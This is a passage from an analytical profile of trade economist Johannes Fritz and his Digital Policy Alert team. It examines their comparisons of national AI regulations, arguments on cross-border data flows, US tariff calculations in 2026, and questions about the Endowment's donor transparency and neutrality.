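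Fritz and Giardini can accept much of this, since they don't want a universal rulebook either and acknowledge that countries have competing interests. But they repeatedly call fragmentation "unintended", as though governments would avoid it if they could see it coming. Endorsing a principle as broad as fairness commits a government to very little, as Fritz and Giardini's own comparison of China and the EU shows. To promote fairness, China requires providers of generative AI to prevent ethnically discriminatory content and adds content moderation. The EU bans social scoring, makes providers of high-risk systems guard against biased training data, and requires human oversight. Some of that gap may come from poor information, but a better database will not close it, because much of it reflects what each government wants to control.

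The game also has outcomes that the ProMarket article leaves out. Companies may evade a rule and stay in the market. They may apply the strictest rule everywhere, as Apple did when it adopted USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them. Or many local regimes may coexist without much harm, if compliance is cheap and scale matters little. Lancieri and colleagues do not think AI fits this last case, because developers have benefited from building a model once and offering it everywhere. They agree with Fritz and Giardini that fragmentation is costly, but disagree with them about whether governments will knowingly accept the cost.

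They also warn that companies might get harmonised rules by persuading governments everywhere to regulate lightly, a danger Fritz and Giardini do not address. Firms would then face no fragmentation, but the public might be less well protected. A case for coordination needs some account of how strict the shared rules should be. Without one, the argument works best for matters where the level of protection is not in dispute, such as the format of an incident report, and for countries that already trust each other's regulators.

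### Other ways to compare AI laws

*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) takes a different approach, rating laws on eleven features, including whether a law has passed, who enforces it, what penalties apply, whom the government consulted, and whether regulators act before or after harm occurs. Its authors read the texts and interviewed regulators and independent experts. They compare only five measures, all of which impose or would impose binding duties: the EU AI Act, China's generative AI rules, Biden's executive order, and the Canadian and Brazilian bills. The other two American texts in Fritz and Giardini's study are excluded because they impose no such duties.

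They criticise earlier frameworks for putting voluntary guidelines beside enforceable law, which can make people seem better protected than they are. The criticism also applies to Fritz and Giardini's percentages, which count a suggestion in the Blueprint as much as a legal duty in China. Fritz and Giardini's team states the legal status of each text, but the percentages don't reflect it. Researchers can also disagree about whether a text is binding. The 2025 authors include the executive order because it obliged developers of the largest models to report the computing power they used, whereas Giardini and colleagues classed it as placing no direct obligations on firms.

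The finding that the rules diverge still holds. If anything, this adds to the divergence, because two countries with identically worded duties can have very different penalties and regulators. A company needs Fritz and Giardini's tags to find out what to print on a synthetic image, but the other list is more useful to a citizen who wants to know whether anyone will check.

### How the rules have changed since 2024

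President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025 and replaced it with one on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. According to DCO's *Policy Tracker*, Trump has since announced a voluntary accord with executives from six AI developers. According to the AI Governance Handbook's *International Regulation* (2026), South Korea has turned its proposals into a binding act, Canada's bill has died, and Brazil's was still before the legislature in May 2026. China's new labelling rules took effect in September 2025 and build on the deep synthesis regulation in the study, as Bird & Bird's *New AI Content Labelling Rules in China* explains.

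The EU has postponed a central part of the AI Act, its duties for high-risk systems. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and entered into force three days later. It moves the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and those for high-risk AI embedded in other products to 2 August 2028, as Clifford Chance's *Tech Policy Unit Horizon Scanner* (2026) set out when Parliament and Council approved the text. It also bans AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The Act's transparency obligations went ahead in August 2026, according to Clifford Chance. Other governments will therefore soon see how the EU's labels and notices work in practice, but they won't have much evidence on its high-risk rules until at least 2028.

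## What is his public role today, and how far does his influence reach?

Fritz has run the St.Gallen Endowment since its creation in 2020. According to the OECD's speaker profile for its 2025 Investment Days, he is also senior fellow for tech policy and business at IMD, and he lectures on economic history, economic thought and digital trade at the universities of Bern and Fribourg and at Oxford's Saïd Business School. His IMD author page, where the latest article dates from June 2024, mentions only Fribourg and leaves out digital trade, so the Bern and Oxford lectureships may be newer.

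The Endowment and IMD signed a partnership in Lausanne on 27 May 2024 that gave the Endowment access to the school's teaching resources and network, according to IMD (2024). The school's president hoped to work out what the Endowment's data on trade, digital regulation and industrial policy mean for companies.

Fritz also has author pages at ProMarket, the Hinrich Foundation, the World Economic Forum and Tech Policy Press, an online publication about technology and democracy. Officials and executives are more likely than academic economists to read these outlets.

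### Data flows and the WTO

His fullest signed argument about data is *Will Digital Services Remain In The Vanguard of The Global Trade Recovery?* (Fritz and Evenett, February 2022). Fritz and Evenett began by noting that world trade in services was 25 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2021 than a year earlier. They feared that badly designed regulation would end this growth.

A firm that sells online abroad almost always has to send a name, an address and perhaps more sensitive details across a border. If it can't tell what regulators will require, expansion becomes riskier and some projects are no longer worthwhile. Fritz and Evenett thought this uncertainty was often as damaging as open favouritism towards local firms, and expected small companies and exporters in developing countries to suffer most.

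Their main example was the transfer of personal data from the European Union to the United States. The EU's Court of Justice had struck down the arrangement that companies relied on, and nobody knew whether the European Commission's substitute, standard contract clauses, would survive another challenge. In December 2021, Austria's data protection authority ruled that a website had transferred data illegally by using Google Analytics, a common tool for measuring visits. The authority added that the same principles applied to other American providers.

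Fritz and Evenett also used counts from the Digital Policy Alert, whose team had recorded 361 changes in data governance in 2021, compared with 129 in competition policy, the next most active area. In the United States, which had no comprehensive federal privacy law, 40 state legislatures had considered or adopted their own.

Fritz and Evenett wanted governments to agree on minimum requirements or on safe harbours, meaning conditions under which a firm can be sure that it complies. They were open to either binding trade obligations or widely accepted best practices. At the WTO, 86 members were negotiating rules for digital trade. By the end of 2021 they had converged on many parts of the text, but not on data flows or on laws that force firms to store data locally.

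The counts are weak evidence for this argument. A government that replaces a vague rule with a clear one adds to the total but reduces uncertainty. Services trade also grew by a quarter during what Fritz and Evenett called a year of "legislative and regulatory overdrive". Much of that growth was a rebound from the pandemic, so it doesn't prove the rules were harmless, but they did not estimate the trade lost to uncertainty.

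The Austrian case supports them better, since a firm could break the rules by using an ordinary tool. But it also shows the limits of their remedy. The Court of Justice had objected to American surveillance of Europeans' data because it violated fundamental rights, which the EU cannot sign away in a trade agreement.

### Japan's proposal

On 17 May 2023 the World Economic Forum published an article by Fritz in Japanese on why data should flow freely and responsibly across borders. The article discussed "data free flow with trust", a concept that Japan's late prime minister Shinzo Abe proposed to encourage data transfers while addressing concerns about privacy and security.

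This is consistent with the 2022 article, in which Fritz and Evenett accepted data protection but objected to its unpredictability. The difficulty with "trust" is that somebody has to decide which countries deserve it. The European Commission had judged the protection in the American case good enough, but the EU's own court disagreed.

### European competitiveness

Fritz and Evenett addressed business leaders in *The crisis in democratic capitalism in Europe is real*, which IMD published on 6 June 2024. They called democratic capitalism the strongest foundation for innovation and entrepreneurship, and warned that European competitiveness was "declining alarmingly". After asking governments in 2022 to regulate more predictably, they now told chief executives that raising productivity was partly their job.

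### Back to tariffs

In 2026 Fritz signed reports on American tariffs, the kind of subject he began his career on. On 20 February the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs President Trump had imposed under a 1977 emergency powers law. The White House responded with a surcharge on most imports under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which was to run for 150 days from 24 February. It first set the rate at 10 per cent, then raised it to 15 per cent two days later.

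Fritz (2026), in *Section 122 in effect*, worked out what each step did to the average American tariff:

| Situation | Average US tariff |
| --- | --- |
| Before the ruling | 15.3% |
| After the ruling, with no replacement | 8.1% |
| With a 10% surcharge | 11.4% |
| With a 15% surcharge | 13.0% |

The 15 per cent surcharge would restore about two-thirds of what the court had removed. Fritz calculated these figures from more than 274,000 trade flows, each covering one country's exports of one narrowly defined product to the United States. He weighted each tariff by the value of trade. He also accounted for 20 preference programmes, which let some goods in at lower rates, and for how often importers use them.

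The surcharge lapsed on 24 July. Two duties under Section 301, which covers unfair foreign trade practices, replaced it. One was on Brazil, and the other, on goods made with forced labour, applied to some sixty economies. In *The US tariff level barely moves as Section 122 lapses*, Fritz (2026) calculated that the average US tariff rose only from 11.0 to 11.2 per cent. By then the average was already closer to his February estimate for a 10 per cent surcharge than to his estimate for a 15 per cent one.

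The average tariff changed little, but the gaps between countries' tariffs widened again. Duties that varied by country replaced a nearly uniform surcharge. Rates rose for China and Brazil, and exemptions covered two-thirds of the trade that would otherwise have faced the forced-labour duty. An exporter competes with suppliers from other countries, so the gap between its tariff and theirs can matter more than the average.

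Fritz also wrote the *GTA US Tariff Statute Reference Guide*, an undated guide to the five laws a president can use to impose tariffs. It compares the reason each law requires, how quickly a president can act, and the limits on rates, products and countries. Section 122, for example, requires a balance-of-payments deficit and caps the rate at 15 per cent.

This is useful reference work, but none of it concerns AI. After he and Giardini updated the Digital Policy Alert's handbook in 2025, other team members signed its main reports on digital policy.

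### What his team writes about AI and digital rules

Giardini (2025), in *Is US Pressure Against Foreign Digital Policy Working?*, found that several governments had made formal commitments on digital policy in tariff deals with the United States. He called these commitments the "visible tip of the iceberg", because entries in the Digital Policy Alert showed that governments were also adapting in other ways. In April 2026 the team published two more studies, one on the commitments in the deals and one on American priorities for digital trade, according to the Digital Policy Alert publications list.

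These findings complicate Fritz and Giardini's 2024 case for coordination, which relied on governments learning from each other. A government that drops a rule to avoid a tariff may also reduce fragmentation, but it doesn't learn whether the rule was any good.

The team's most regular publication is a monthly roundup in Tech Policy Press, meant to inform American decision-makers about the other G20 countries. Maria Buza writes it with changing co-authors. Fritz's name is not on the 2026 issues, so they show what his organisation monitors, not his opinions.

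The issue of 6 November 2026, by Buza and Sherif Taha, covers October's developments in content moderation, AI, competition and data governance. Buza and Taha link each finding to its database entry. They say the team covers over 60 jurisdictions, up from the about 50 given on the database's older pages. Their AI highlights included a European Commission consultation on procedures for enforcing the AI Act and China's proposal to add 23 AI technologies to its export controls. They also reported that Italy named the authorities that will apply the AI Act, Japan set up a council on AI and digital reform, and the EU and Canada issued a joint statement on AI safety and governance.

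The roundups cover court cases and enforcement as well as new laws. In the July issue, Buza and Aishwarya Vaithyanathan reported that China's internet regulator had taken down more than 1,300 AI products after investigating applications run by companies including Huawei, Alibaba and DeepSeek. They also reported a Munich court's finding that Suno, an AI music generator, had infringed copyright in training its model and in the songs it produced. The roundups are terse and factual, with little comment on whether what governments did was wise.

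The series also covers rules about the most powerful AI systems. In the September issue, Buza and Şeymanur Yönt Gökcen recorded that 20 governments and the EU had adopted *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Fritz himself does not appear to have taken a public position on catastrophic risk from AI or on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In his signed work on AI rules, "safety" refers to the OECD principle of that name.

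### Who uses the databases

The OECD's speaker profile describes the Endowment as "relied upon by governments, international organisations, and leading firms for neutral baselines", but speakers usually supply such profiles themselves. Digital Policy Alert's *Our Story* makes a similar claim about international organisations, regulators and companies, but names none of them. The University of St.Gallen's *New Foundation created to take forward the work* (2020) makes the more specific claim that the WTO uses Global Trade Alert reports as a reference, but the university co-founded the Endowment.

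Independent evidence of influence is much better for the trade database than for the digital one. Other economists have used the COVID-19 dataset, and financial journalists use the tariff figures. Three days after the Supreme Court's ruling, investingLive (2026), a market news site, reported Global Trade Alert's calculations of which countries would gain and lose from a 15 per cent surcharge. By those calculations, Brazil, China and India would gain because they had faced very high tariffs before, while traditional American allies would do worse.

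The clearest outside use of the Digital Policy Alert is by Tech Policy Press, which publishes the roundups every month. *The Year of the Teeth*, a January 2026 report on data protection in Africa, also draws on the database, though the team lists the report among its own publications. In December 2025 the team published two studies in German on Swiss regulation of online platforms, one on which services the rules should cover and the other on users' rights in content moderation. Both drew lessons from the EU's Digital Services Act. If Swiss lawmakers took up any of those lessons, that would be firmer evidence of influence than a list of unnamed users.

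There is little public evidence so far that a government changed an AI rule because of Fritz's comparisons. Such influence would be hard to trace, since officials can use a clause from a free database without citing it. But his access to officials and wide readership are not enough to show that he has changed officials' minds.

### Funding and neutrality

The Endowment's founders are known, but it keeps information about donors confidential "according to Swiss law unless disclosure is requested". It does not explain who may request disclosure. The Digital Policy Alert donation page invites gifts from $10 to $5,000 and lists Fritz as the contact for larger ones.

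A reader therefore can't count on learning whether a company pays for research on the rules it has to follow. No evidence has emerged that a donor influenced an entry or a report. Still, large technology firms would gain from some of the coordination Fritz recommends, so it would help to know whether any of them donate. Evenett had wanted the Global Trade Alert to be visibly independent of any single funder, and confidential donations make that independence harder to show, even if it is real. The Endowment could largely resolve this concern by publishing the names of its biggest donors and the share of funding each provides.

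IMD and the Endowment both describe the organisation as neutral. Its co-founder, the Max Schmidheiny Foundation, is more open about its purpose, writing in *Partnerships* that the Endowment "counters economic nationalism" by making economic policy transparent, and that governments without good information have taken "a wave of poorly designed actions". The foundation describes its own principles as classical liberalism, which favours free markets and limited government.

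A free trader can still record a tariff accurately, and a protectionist could use Fritz's averages without sharing his views. The problem is greater for AI rules, because governments disagree about whether, and how closely, to make those rules fit together. The Digital Policy Alert team's stated mission includes "fostering a regulatory ecosystem that is interoperable", and Fritz takes a side in that dispute when he recommends coordination, even if his database entries are neutral.
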